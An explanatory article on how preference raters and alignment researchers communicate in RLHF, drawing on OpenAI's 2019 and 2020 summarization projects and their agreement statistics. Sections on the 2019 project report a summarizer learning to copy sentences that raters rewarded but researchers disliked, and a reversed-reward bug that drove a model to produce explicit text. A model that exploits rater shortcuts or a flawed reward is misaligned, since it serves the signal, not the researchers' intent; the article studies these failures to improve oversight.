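# Direct communication channels between preference raters and alignment researchers

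## Who rates, who wants the ratings, and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it using the judgments of raters, who are paid to read its outputs and mark which ones are better. Research papers also call raters labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers. The researchers who design the training decide what "better" should mean and write instructions for the raters. They depend on the raters to apply those instructions to tens of thousands of cases, some of which the instructions do not settle.

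A rater who is unsure about a label may be able to ask a researcher in a chat room or on a call. Or the rater may work for a company that only passes instructions to raters and finished labels back to researchers. Much of the public evidence on whether this difference affects the labels comes from a few projects at OpenAI between 2019 and 2022.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The unit of work is the preference comparison, in which a rater reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best one. The prompt is the text the model responds to, such as a question or a Reddit post to summarize. One or more versions of the model write the outputs.

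Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 such choices between pairs of summaries. With them they trained a reward model, a second language model altered so that it returns a single number, a score, for any prompt and output. Training raises the score of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. For a prompt *x*, a chosen output *a* and a rejected output *b*, it reduces the quantity

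loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),

averaged over all comparisons. Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater would pick *a*. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. The loss is large wherever the reward model gave a low probability to what the rater in fact chose.

Raters can also compare more than two outputs at a time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had raters pick the best of four. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine outputs at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine.

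In the last step, the original model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the original model towards outputs that score well. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs somewhat like those the raters saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon and colleagues ran this last step for a million outputs, so each human choice influenced many automatic scores. If the raters share a misunderstanding, the reward model learns it too, and the loss does not separate it from the preferences the researchers wanted. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons themselves, but they still depend on raters' judgments, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models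 of RLHF Annotation*.

### Vendor-sourced and vendor-mediated work

Few laboratories recruit all their raters themselves. A vendor is a company, such as Scale AI or Surge AI, that supplies a laboratory with raters or finished labels. Raters are vendor-sourced if a vendor recruited them, regardless of who instructs them and answers their questions. Work is vendor-mediated if the vendor's staff also instruct the raters, answer their questions and check their work, so that raters and researchers have no direct contact.

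Scale's name appears in all three of the OpenAI papers above, but that doesn't establish who answered the raters' questions, which is what matters here. Ziegler and colleagues' work was vendor-mediated: they gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, sent it items through its API and received choices back. Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through Scale, the labeling service Lionbridge and the freelancing platform Upwork, but trained them directly on their own website. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In both of these later cases, the raters were at most vendor-sourced.

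The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a laboratory buys preference data. The laboratory and the vendor agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical small contract, and the early weeks are largely for calibration. The laboratory can correct a misunderstanding between batches if someone notices it in the labels.

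### One doubtful comparison by four routes

An invented example makes the possible routes easier to compare. A tenant writes on Reddit that her landlord has kept her $900 deposit over a stained carpet. She moved out in May, has photographs, and wants to know whether to go to court. Summary A reads: "Landlord kept my deposit. Should I take him to court?" This is accurate but omits the amount, the carpet and the photographs. Summary B includes all three but gives the wrong month for her move, March instead of May.

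Even good written instructions can leave a rater unsure how to make this choice. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to put "essence" above accuracy and accuracy above brevity, but warned that there were no firm rules for trading one against another and that raters would learn this through practice and feedback. Their rubrics for a separate task, scoring summaries from 1 to 7, were more exact. Any contradiction of the post, however small, capped accuracy at 5, and leaving out one important piece of information put coverage at 4. Summary A would get a 7 for accuracy and perhaps a 4 for coverage, and Summary B a 5 and perhaps a 7, but the rater still wouldn't know whether the researchers consider the error or the omission worse.

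Suppose she posts the pair in a chat room. A researcher replies that B is better because the month makes no difference to the tenant's question, but that a wrong sum would have made A better. Everyone in the room can read the reply, including raters who had been choosing A without questioning it, and the researcher can paste it into the instructions. But newer messages may bury the reply by evening, or another rater may answer before the researcher does. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that raters who exchange information can anchor on one another's choices or go along with them to avoid conflict. Raters could therefore adopt a colleague's confident guess as a rule without any researcher having approved it.

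Office hours are a set time when any rater can bring questions to researchers. A rater might bring a pair of responses she found hard to compare, and the researcher can ask why she hesitated. Her answer might show that she took "accuracy" to include spelling, a confusion she would never have thought to post about. This back and forth is hard to get any other way. But the rater may have judged many similar pairs before she could ask, only the people present hear the answer, and it reaches the written instructions only if somebody adds it.

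A question queue is a list where raters post questions or flag comparisons they are unsure about. A researcher or project lead reviews the list later and may find, for example, thirty flags about small factual slips, then write one rule to cover them all. Because the questions come with examples attached, a queue is the most direct way to turn them into instructions. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they compiled common questions from a small initial group of raters into a list of answers for the larger group. Other raters can see an answer before it reaches the instructions only if the list is open to them. A direct channel is any means by which a rater can ask a researcher something and get an answer from that researcher, so a queue that only a vendor's project lead reads does not qualify, however fast the replies.

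The last route goes through the vendor's project manager. The instruction document doesn't cover the case, so the manager has to guess or forward the question to the laboratory. A forwarded question may reach the researcher as a paraphrase, without the two summaries that prompted it, and the ruling comes back through the manager. Other raters learn of the ruling if the manager circulates it. The shared instructions change only if the manager raises the matter with the laboratory and it acts. A manager who knows what the researchers want may answer as well as they would. But if the manager doesn't forward the question, the researchers receive a label for B and never find out that their instructions had a gap.

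### Three rates of agreement

Researcher-rater agreement is the share of comparisons on which a rater and a researcher choose the same output. Inter-rater agreement is the same measure for two raters, and researcher-researcher agreement is the same measure for two researchers. Having two people judge the same items takes extra labels, so laboratories usually measure agreement on a sample. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single rater but drew about 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. When they compared raters with researchers, they excluded comparisons where either person had expressed indifference.

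Researcher-rater agreement comes closest to measuring what a direct channel is meant to achieve. It should be compared with the researchers' agreement with one another, since raters can hardly match a standard on which the researchers are divided. Raters can still agree with researchers more often than the researchers agree among themselves. Suppose every two-way comparison has one intended answer and each researcher independently misses it 16% of the time. Two researchers agree when both hit it or both miss it, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. A rater who never missed would agree with each of them 84% of the time.

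All three rates depend on how difficult the items are. The researchers in OpenAI's 2020 project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest. If a laboratory switched to easier pairs, agreement would rise even if its raters and its contact with them stayed the same.

The rates also depend on how many outputs the rater chooses from. Someone who picks at random agrees with a researcher half the time when there are two outputs and a quarter of the time when there are four. If *p* is the observed agreement and *n* the number of equally likely options, chance-corrected agreement is

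(p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The numerator is the margin over chance and the denominator is the largest possible margin, so random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Agreement of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60 with two options, and (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73 with four. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives the same quantity as 1 − n(1 − p)/(n − 1), under the name Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S.

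As James notes, S assumes that all options are equally likely. Cohen's kappa drops that assumption by replacing 1/n with the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each picks each option. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. The correction tends to be small for preference comparisons, since a laboratory can shuffle the order of the outputs so that neither position is better on average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), for example, pairs of raters agreed on 72.1% of two-way picks, which gives an S of 0.44. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

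The simple formula assumes that raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, which is too low when one answer is much more common than the other. The raters in that study also answered a yes-or-no question, and they said yes only 11.8% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 79% of items, so the formula would greatly overstate how much the raters agreed beyond chance.

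### What a high rate leaves open

James separates reliability, which is how consistently people apply a scheme, from validity, which is whether the scheme captures what it is meant to. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. Crude or slanted guidelines can produce high agreement, and tight deadlines may too, because they push people towards the same superficial cues.

Raters may therefore agree with one another on a standard the researchers do not share. If everyone in the invented project takes "better" to mean "more informative", they will choose Summary B each time, and would do so even if it had got the sum wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure with the word "helpful", which one person reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive. A rater with the unintended reading can be consistent, so asking her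 the same question twice will not reveal it. The paper suggests, among other things, studying how raters interpret the criteria. One way to do that is for researchers to talk with the raters.

Measuring researcher-rater agreement would catch that mistake, but not mistakes that both sides make. If a rater and a researcher both skim the tenant's post, they will both miss the wrong month and agree on B for a bad reason. Some errors of this kind are probably systematic. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge language models' answers favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Researchers may share this habit, and a direct channel could pass it on to raters who did not have it.

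A prior question is whether raters should agree with researchers at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, supplying independent evidence, and representing the public with some authority of their own. Testing raters against gold labels, answers that the designers treat as correct, fits the first role. Stiennon and colleagues used raters in this way. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparing themselves. The 3,603 raters in five countries who produced the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were instead told to follow their individual opinion and not an external rubric, though they could ask questions during training to clarify the task. If a researcher had told them that a wrong month matters less than a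 missing carpet, agreement would have risen, but the data would no longer have reflected the raters' own opinions.

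## OpenAI's 2019 preference data, collected through Scale's interface

In 2019, OpenAI researchers used raters' choices to adjust a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model for four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the happiest continuation (the sentiment task) or the most vividly descriptive one. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. The Reddit task is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put before summaries of their own posts. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 best-of-four choices were enough for each continuation task, while their main summarization models used 60,000 each.

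Raters preferred the continuation models to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarization models went wrong in a way that raters rewarded but the researchers disliked.

### From the instructions to a freelancer's label

The researchers wrote only a few lines of instructions. For TL;DR, they described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. They described a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the post. The instructions did not cover copying, length, or how to weigh one flaw against another. The researchers relied on example comparisons they had labeled themselves to convey the rest. For the continuation tasks, there were only about 50 of these examples.

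Scale used this material to teach the task to a small group of trusted raters, then had several of them answer the same items. When they agreed on an item, it became a benchmark, with their shared choice as its gold label. Scale mixed these benchmarks with new items for a much larger group of freelancers, used the answers to estimate each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly. OpenAI received each remaining freelancer's choice only as a number from 0 to 3 indicating the output picked.

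According to Scale AI's November 2019 blog post *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, Scale normally had several people work on each item and held finished batches back until it knew more about their raters. But OpenAI wanted labels within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 an hour, so Scale had to return each label as soon as one person had produced it. Benchmark items became its main protection against bad work.

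The benchmark items tested whether freelancers agreed with Scale's trusted raters, who knew what the researchers wanted only from the instructions and examples. If the trusted raters had misread the task, screening would have favored freelancers who misread it in the same way. The one check against the researchers' own judgment was a small sample of items that OpenAI had labeled. Scale had its workers relabel this sample every day, with an automatic alert if quality fell too low. The relabeling could show that raters were departing from the researchers' choices, but not why.

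The benchmark items were also easier than the real work, because trusted raters were more likely to agree on clear cases. Scale AI acknowledged this but considered it acceptable, since the aim was to remove dishonest or unqualified raters while leaving room for personal preference. But a freelancer could pass the benchmark and still judge unclear cases differently from the researchers.

OpenAI saw little of this process. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale used extra questions to find good workers and threw away data from poor ones, but none of these details were "exposed to customers". A researcher who can't see which raters failed, or on which items, can't tell carelessness from a different reading of the instructions.

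### How often raters and researchers agreed

Ziegler and colleagues measured label quality after collecting the data. Five different raters had answered each item in a 5% subset. The researchers sampled 100 of these items, all with outputs from the original GPT-2, and two of the paper's authors labeled each one. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same output out of four.

| | Sentiment | TL;DR |
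|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates at which researchers agreed with raters, but the table in its appendix gives those figures as the rates at which pairs of raters agreed with each other. The table is probably right. Its two rows involving researchers depend on only two people's answers per item, which would explain their wider margins of ±5 points.

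On either version, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. Careless work is one possible reason. Suppose a rater judges like a researcher on some items and picks at random on the rest. To match researchers 44% of the time on sentiment, the rater would have to judge like a researcher on about 51% of items (0.51 × 62% + 0.49 × 25% = 44%). Two such raters would both judge like researchers on about 26% of items and would agree with each other about 35% of the time. The measured rate was 38%, so carelessness could account for most of the sentiment result.

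The same calculation fails for TL;DR. It implies that raters who matched researchers 38% of the time would judge like them on 36% of items and agree with each other only 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. Even if they all guessed on the same difficult items, they would agree with each other no more often than with the researchers. The TL;DR raters therefore seem to have shared some standard that the researchers did not. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the gap between 38% and 46% is not much larger than the margins of error.

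Whatever that standard was, it was probably not a preference for copied text. OpenAI's 2019 blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, reports that only about 4% of the sentences in the original GPT-2's TL;DR summaries were copied from the post being summarized, which is too little copying to matter much. The benchmark items also came from the original GPT-2, so researchers could hardly have used them to detect raters who chose summaries because they were copied.

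### How the summarizer learned to copy

After training, the TL;DR model copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and the news model did so 98% of the time. Raters preferred the TL;DR model's summary to the human-written one 96% of the time in a test on 1,024 posts, with three raters voting on each. For news articles the figure was 84%. The researchers disagreed. They found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

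Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 TL;DR summaries by the original GPT-2 and found only six without unsupported claims. The model occasionally copied a sentence, and those sentences were usually true. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, so they had good reason to choose copied text. The reward model learned to score copied text highly, and reinforcement learning produced more of it. After that training, 26 of 30 summaries were accurate. A version of GPT-2 trained only on human-written summaries copied far less, but only eight of its 30 summaries were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly.

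Accuracy can't explain why raters preferred copied text to human summaries that were also accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were saving time by picking whichever summary copied the post. Checking for copying is much faster than checking whether a summary represents the post well. The raters' other choices fit this suspicion. They preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human summary 97% of the time, and to the trained model's summary 55% of the time. But the researchers inferred the shortcut from choices alone. Talking with a few raters might have shown whether they were saving time or thought that a summary should keep the writer's own words.

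The test could not have exposed the problem by itself, because the judges came from the same pool of Scale raters whose choices were used to train the model. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. A model that has learned its raters' habits will get good ratings from them whether or not the habits are good.

For news articles, the raters may have been partly right. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the researchers trained their own raters, who also preferred an article's first three sentences to its human summary. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the rater strongly favored the first three sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.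 The researchers concluded that their raters' judgments were reasonable.

Reddit posts are a clearer case. The 2019 raters preferred simple copying on them almost every time, but it did poorly in 2020. Some of the difference may come from the human summaries, since Stiennon and colleagues had removed the shortest ones, which tended to be low quality. This seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

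### Fast turnaround and missing contact

Ziegler and colleagues blamed online data collection for their failure to detect and penalize the copying shortcut. Raters judged outputs from the latest version of the model while it was still training, and their choices went straight into the next version of the reward model. OpenAI retrained the summarization reward models 19 times in a run. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels could already have shaped the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

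The 2019 results can't show how much of the damage came from the fast turnaround, because even the experiments that used only outputs from the original GPT-2, and so didn't need quick labels, went through the same fast process. OpenAI's next summarization project can't show this either, because it switched to large batches and put researchers in direct contact with raters at the same time.

Another shortcut in the same project suggests what a vendor can catch without such contact. On the descriptiveness task, the most descriptive continuation was usually also the longest, so a rater could pass the benchmark items by always picking the longest. Scale noticed in an audit that quality had dipped, and saw that raters were spending less time on each item. It added benchmark items in which the longest option was wrong, and Scale AI reported that this corrected the problem. Scale could do this under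 the same demand for quick labels because the instructions made clear that raters should count vivid physical details, so choosing by length was plainly a mistake. The summarization instructions did not make it a mistake to favor copied text, so a slower process would have given Scale more time to remove careless raters but no reason to remove those who favored copying.

Someone had to decide that copying was a fault and tell the raters. A direct channel might have made this happen sooner. A conscientious rater who saw four summaries copied from the same post might have asked whether that was acceptable, and the question would have revealed the gap in the instructions. A rater who was using copying to save time would have had little reason to ask. The researchers could also have found the problem themselves, since they regularly labeled the models' outputs during the experiments. Once they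 noticed the copying, they could have sent Scale one more line of instructions. The missing channel therefore probably contributed to the problem, but less than the instructions did by leaving out something the researchers cared about.

Ziegler and colleagues saw a need to learn more from raters than which output they had picked. Choosing among four summaries is hard when each has a different flaw, and the researchers struggled to be consistent themselves. They suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real. Such comments could also have exposed the copying shortcut, for example if raters kept objecting to accurate summaries because the wording differed from the post.

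### The overnight bug and the Andon cord

A separate accident led the researchers to propose a much more direct role for raters. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally, training pushes the model towards outputs with a high value of

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here r is again the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to output *y* for prompt *x*, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term is the drift penalty, and β sets its strength. Reversing the sign of R as a whole would normally produce gibberish, because the model would then earn reward for moving away from natural language. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well. The two reversals appear to have cancelled out for the penalty, leaving the model to pursue

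−r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

or fluent text that raters would dislike as much as possible. The instructions for the sentiment task had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had ended.

If raters were judging the model's outputs during that run, their labels could not have corrected it. The more clearly they rejected explicit text, the better the reward model would have predicted what they disliked, and the reversed sign meant the language model was trained to produce it. The four-way format also gave raters no way to object, because a rater who saw four obscene continuations could only choose the least bad one.

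Ziegler and colleagues suggested adapting Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line when they spot a problem. In their version, any rater could stop a training run that was going wrong. A chat room would have been less useful that night, because a sleeping researcher would not have seen a message until morning. For the cord to work, a signal from Scale's freelancers would have to reach OpenAI's training system without waiting for a project manager. OpenAI would also have to guard against false alarms, perhaps by pausing a run only after several raters had objected independently.

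The cord would work best with online collection, which also made quality control difficult. When researchers collect labels in batches, raters don't see what a new version of the model produces until the next batch arrives, and by then the run is over. The cord would also catch only faults that raters recognize, so the raters who preferred copied summaries would have had no reason to pull it.

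## OpenAI's 2020 summarization project: chat room, office hours and video calls

For its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI collected comparisons in large batches and retrained its models between batches. Its researchers dealt directly with the raters, in what Stiennon and colleagues call a "hands-on relationship". Their paper is the fullest published account of direct channels between raters and researchers.

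The models again summarized Reddit posts, this time in fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Raters now chose between two summaries instead of four. About 80 raters took part, according to OpenAI's September 2020 blog post about the project.

The raters came through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. Unlike Scale's raters in 2019, they worked on OpenAI's own website and could ask questions of the researchers who had written the instructions. Stiennon and colleagues don't break down agreement by recruiter, so their results can't show whether the recruiter made a difference.

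OpenAI paid raters by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, so they lost no pay when they stopped to ask a question. According to the blog post, the close relationship was also possible because OpenAI hired contractors instead of using a crowdsourcing site. Crowdsourcing sites typically split work into small tasks for a large and changing group of people, and a researcher can't easily follow up with someone who labels ten items and leaves. The 2020 paper thanks 36 of its raters by name.

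### Five steps from the researchers' labels to the raters'

The researchers first judged many summaries themselves. They also hired a few raters to do the same comparisons and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for the larger group. A disagreement can mean that somebody misread the post, or that the two people want different things from a summary. If they want different things, the instructions need another line, which is easier to add before raters have produced tens of thousands of labels.

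New raters then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reason, a rater could draw the wrong lesson. In the invented case of the tenant's deposit, she might conclude from the choice of Summary B that longer summaries are better. Learning that the wrong month has no bearing on the tenant's question gives her a rule she can apply to other posts.

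OpenAI kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. It also dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. This selection probably raised the project's agreement figures.

In the third step, raters compared summaries in large batches. Before seeing the Reddit post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss.

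One example appears in the documentation for the data that Stiennon and colleagues released. A man writes that a speeding driver hit his car, and he wants to know whether an investigation could prove the other driver's speed. A model's summary mentions the accident and "driving way faster than usual" but doesn't make clear who was speeding. In her note, the rater asked whether fast driving caused the accident. She also found the human-written summary unclear, but chose it with a confidence score of 8 on a nine-point scale.

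A researcher can learn more from notes like these than from the rater's choice alone. If a rater picks the wrong summary, her note may show that she misunderstood it, in which case reminding her of the instructions would not address the problem.

In the fourth step, the researchers gave raters feedback. Because 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, the researchers could see where raters disagreed and show them those cases. This helps a rater who has made an isolated mistake, but it could also pull a careful rater towards a mistaken majority unless a researcher has judged the item too.

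From time to time, the researchers did some of the same comparisons as the raters to measure how often each rater agreed with them. One rater's confidence score of 7 may be as reliable as another's 9, so the researchers also worked out a threshold for each rater above which her choices should match theirs 80% of the time. They used only labels above these thresholds when deciding which trained reward model to keep.

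### How raters could reach the researchers

Raters used a shared chat room to ask for clarification and to discuss difficult comparisons with one another. Stiennon and colleagues published one comparison of the kind they might have discussed. In it, a woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14. She fears she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She is also struggling to organize her bridal party.

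Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It is slightly inaccurate, since the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which leaves out most of her situation. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example from ten close votes because the more accurate summary covers less, which makes the comparison harder than most.

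The instructions generally gave more weight to a summary's essence than to its accuracy, which favors A, but they allowed exceptions. A researcher could settle the question with two sentences in the chat room. Raters could also settle it among themselves, and the paper doesn't report how often researchers joined these discussions or corrected what raters had agreed on.

The researchers also held office hours. Of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. When it is 3 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, it is 6 or 7 a.m. the next day in Manila, so a single weekly session would have suited some raters much better than others. A chat room is easier to use across time zones, though a rater may finish the batch before getting an answer.

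Researchers occasionally held one-on-one video calls with raters to discuss their disagreements. These calls can catch a problem that a chat room or office hours would probably miss, because a rater who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask a question. But researchers who have judged some of the same comparisons can see that she keeps choosing differently and ask her why.

The list of answers to common questions belonged to a separate task, scoring summaries from 1 to 7, which a few raters had tested first. Raters were unsure when to give a 6 for accuracy, because any error capped the score at 5 and a flawless summary scored 7. The instructions referred anyone confused about this to the list.

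The list of answers grew out of a trial rather than a running list of open questions, and the paper does not describe a question queue. The website gave raters space to raise a concern about a comparison or explain their decision, which kept each comment attached to the summaries that prompted it. The paper doesn't specify whether raters could expect a reply.

The researchers read some of these explanations and confirmed that raters had good reasons for preferring the first three sentences of some news articles to the human-written summaries. In 2019 they could see only the raters' choices.

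It is unknown how much raters used any of these channels. The paper gives no response times and no counts of questions, office-hour visits or calls. The released data labels each comparison with a code for the rater, so others can study how individual raters' choices changed between batches. But the documented format has no field for whether a rater had asked about or discussed an item, so the data can't be used to check whether raters who asked more questions agreed more with the researchers.

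### How often raters and researchers agreed

The table below gives the published agreement rates for three sets of comparisons. The margins are one standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary from sample to sample.

| Comparisons | A researcher and a rater | Two researchers | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% | 69 ± 2% |
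| All comparisons used to train the reward model | 73 ± 3% | not reported | 72% |
| Final tests against human-written Reddit summaries | 73 ± 3% | not reported | 73 ± 2% |

Stiennon and colleagues emphasize the first row because it covers the summaries that researchers had judged most often. The "supervised" model had learned only from human-written summaries, before any training on raters' choices. Raters appear to have agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. But the gap of about four points is well within noise, because its standard error is about 4.6 points if the two rates came from independent samples. The safer conclusion is that raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

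Even that may be a little generous. If raters had been more consistent than researchers, two raters should have agreed with each other more often than two researchers did. On these summaries they seem to have agreed less often, 69% of the time. If all three rates came from the same people judging the same items, it would be odd for raters to agree with researchers more often than either group agreed internally. Chance could explain some of this, or the researchers may have happened to relabel more work by their better raters.

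The 73% estimate for the whole training set is therefore a better guide to the labels OpenAI used. It averages over all raters and gives more weight to those who did more comparisons. The rate varied from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Corrected for chance, those rates are 0.30 and 0.70, and the 73% average is 0.46.

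Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but these judgments were not independent, because each researcher already knew what the other thought. If one points out that a summary mixes up two people, the other will probably switch, but a researcher might also switch just to end the argument. Either way, a disagreement becomes an agreement. They would have had to judge new comparisons separately afterwards to show whether discussion had brought their standards closer.

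The 95% does suggest that few of their disagreements came from fixed differences in taste. Most of the others could have been oversights or different weightings that a short conversation resolved. A conversation between a researcher and a rater might resolve similar disagreements, which is encouraging for direct channels. But raters also discussed hard comparisons in the chat room. If some of those comparisons came from the shared pool, discussion will also have raised the measured agreement between raters.

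Raters and researchers had disagreed about copying in 2019, but the 2020 data shows no sign of the same split. Stiennon and colleagues calculated how often people chose the summary that shared more wording with the post. On the supervised model's summaries, raters did so 58 ± 1% of the time and researchers 62 ± 4%. Raters also didn't treat accuracy as enough by itself. In one published example, a summary that copied the first two sentences of a post earned 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3 overall.

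Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. When comparing the supervised model's summaries, raters chose the longer one 54 ± 1% of the time and researchers did so 56 ± 4% of the time. If this preference was a bias, both groups probably had it, and more contact between them would not have removed it.

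Agreement may also have fallen as the models improved. Raters agreed with one another 60 ± 6% of the time when comparing two summaries by the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, and 71 ± 3% of the time for the supervised model of the same size. Two good summaries of the same post may differ only slightly, which makes it harder to agree on which is better. The paper doesn't report how often raters agreed with researchers on the final model's pairs, so its 77% figure for that agreement comes from a stage when the comparisons were easier.

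Kaufmann and colleagues credit the hands-on relationship with the project's high agreement, but OpenAI introduced it at the same time as labeling in batches, its own screening of raters and a simpler choice between two options.

### Majority votes, weaker raters and drift

Combining several raters' judgments by majority vote reduced some of their disagreement with the researchers without any conversation. On comparisons that enough raters had judged, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common choice among three raters matched them 77% of the time. Voting can correct a mistake that only one of the three makes, but not a misreading they all share.

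A rough calculation suggests that the raters mostly made individual mistakes, with little misreading common to all of them. If, as before, each researcher misses the intended answer 16% of the time, a rater who matches them 72% of the time must miss it about 18% of the time. If three such raters make unrelated mistakes, their majority choice is right about 92% of the time and matches a researcher 78% of the time, close to the measured rate of 77%. The calculation assumes that all comparisons were equally hard, which they were not.

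On the supervised model's summaries, the majority vote of three or more raters matched researchers even more often, 84 ± 3% of the time. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, because collecting three would have meant a third as many comparisons.

The researchers tried leaving out labels from raters who agreed with them less often, but this did not improve the reward model. Leaving out choices that raters had made with low confidence made it worse. Even a rater who agrees with researchers only 65% of the time provides more right labels than wrong ones, and many of her mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons. On the supervised model's summaries, the larger reward model agreed with researchers 78 ± 4% of the time, about as often as individual raters did, although most of the comparisons it was trained on had been labeled only once.

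If closer contact only makes individual raters a little more consistent, the reward model may gain almost nothing, because training on many labels already averages out much of their inconsistency. Contact should matter more when many raters share a misunderstanding, as they seem to have done in 2019. The filtering results can't test that, because the researchers scored reward models largely by how well they predicted raters' choices, and a model that has learned a shared misunderstanding will do well on such a test. Onboarding had also removed the weakest candidates, so the project provides no evidence of what would have happened if they had stayed.

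The researchers also worried about "labeler drift", the possibility that raters' standards might shift as people gained experience and new raters joined. Most batches included some comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred the human-written summary. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

That is reassuring, but the check would have missed any change that affected both kinds of summary equally, such as raters becoming more forgiving of small errors. The steady rate also doesn't show whether the chat room helped. Regular contact may have kept raters close to the standard they had learned in training, or their standards may have been stable without it.

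### The cost of close contact

All this took thousands of hours of raters' time and, in the paper's words, "significant researcher time". As a result, Stiennon and colleagues could not collect enough good human-written summaries to test fairly whether raters' time would have been better spent writing summaries for a model to imitate. They don't divide the researchers' time between writing instructions, relabeling and answering questions, so it is unknown how much time the direct channels alone took.

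The project's technical work is easier to reproduce than its work with raters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists more than 20 details of the training process and describes itself as the first open reproduction of the project's scaling results. Anyone trying to reproduce the work with raters would have to guess how long the office hours lasted, how quickly researchers answered and how many raters failed the training.

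Stiennon and colleagues also doubted that their approach would suit every task. They thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, so researchers could reasonably set the standard and teach it to raters. They argued that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and people affected by the technology should help define good behavior and work as raters. Raters on such a project would need a way to change researchers' minds, as well as a way to ask them what they want.

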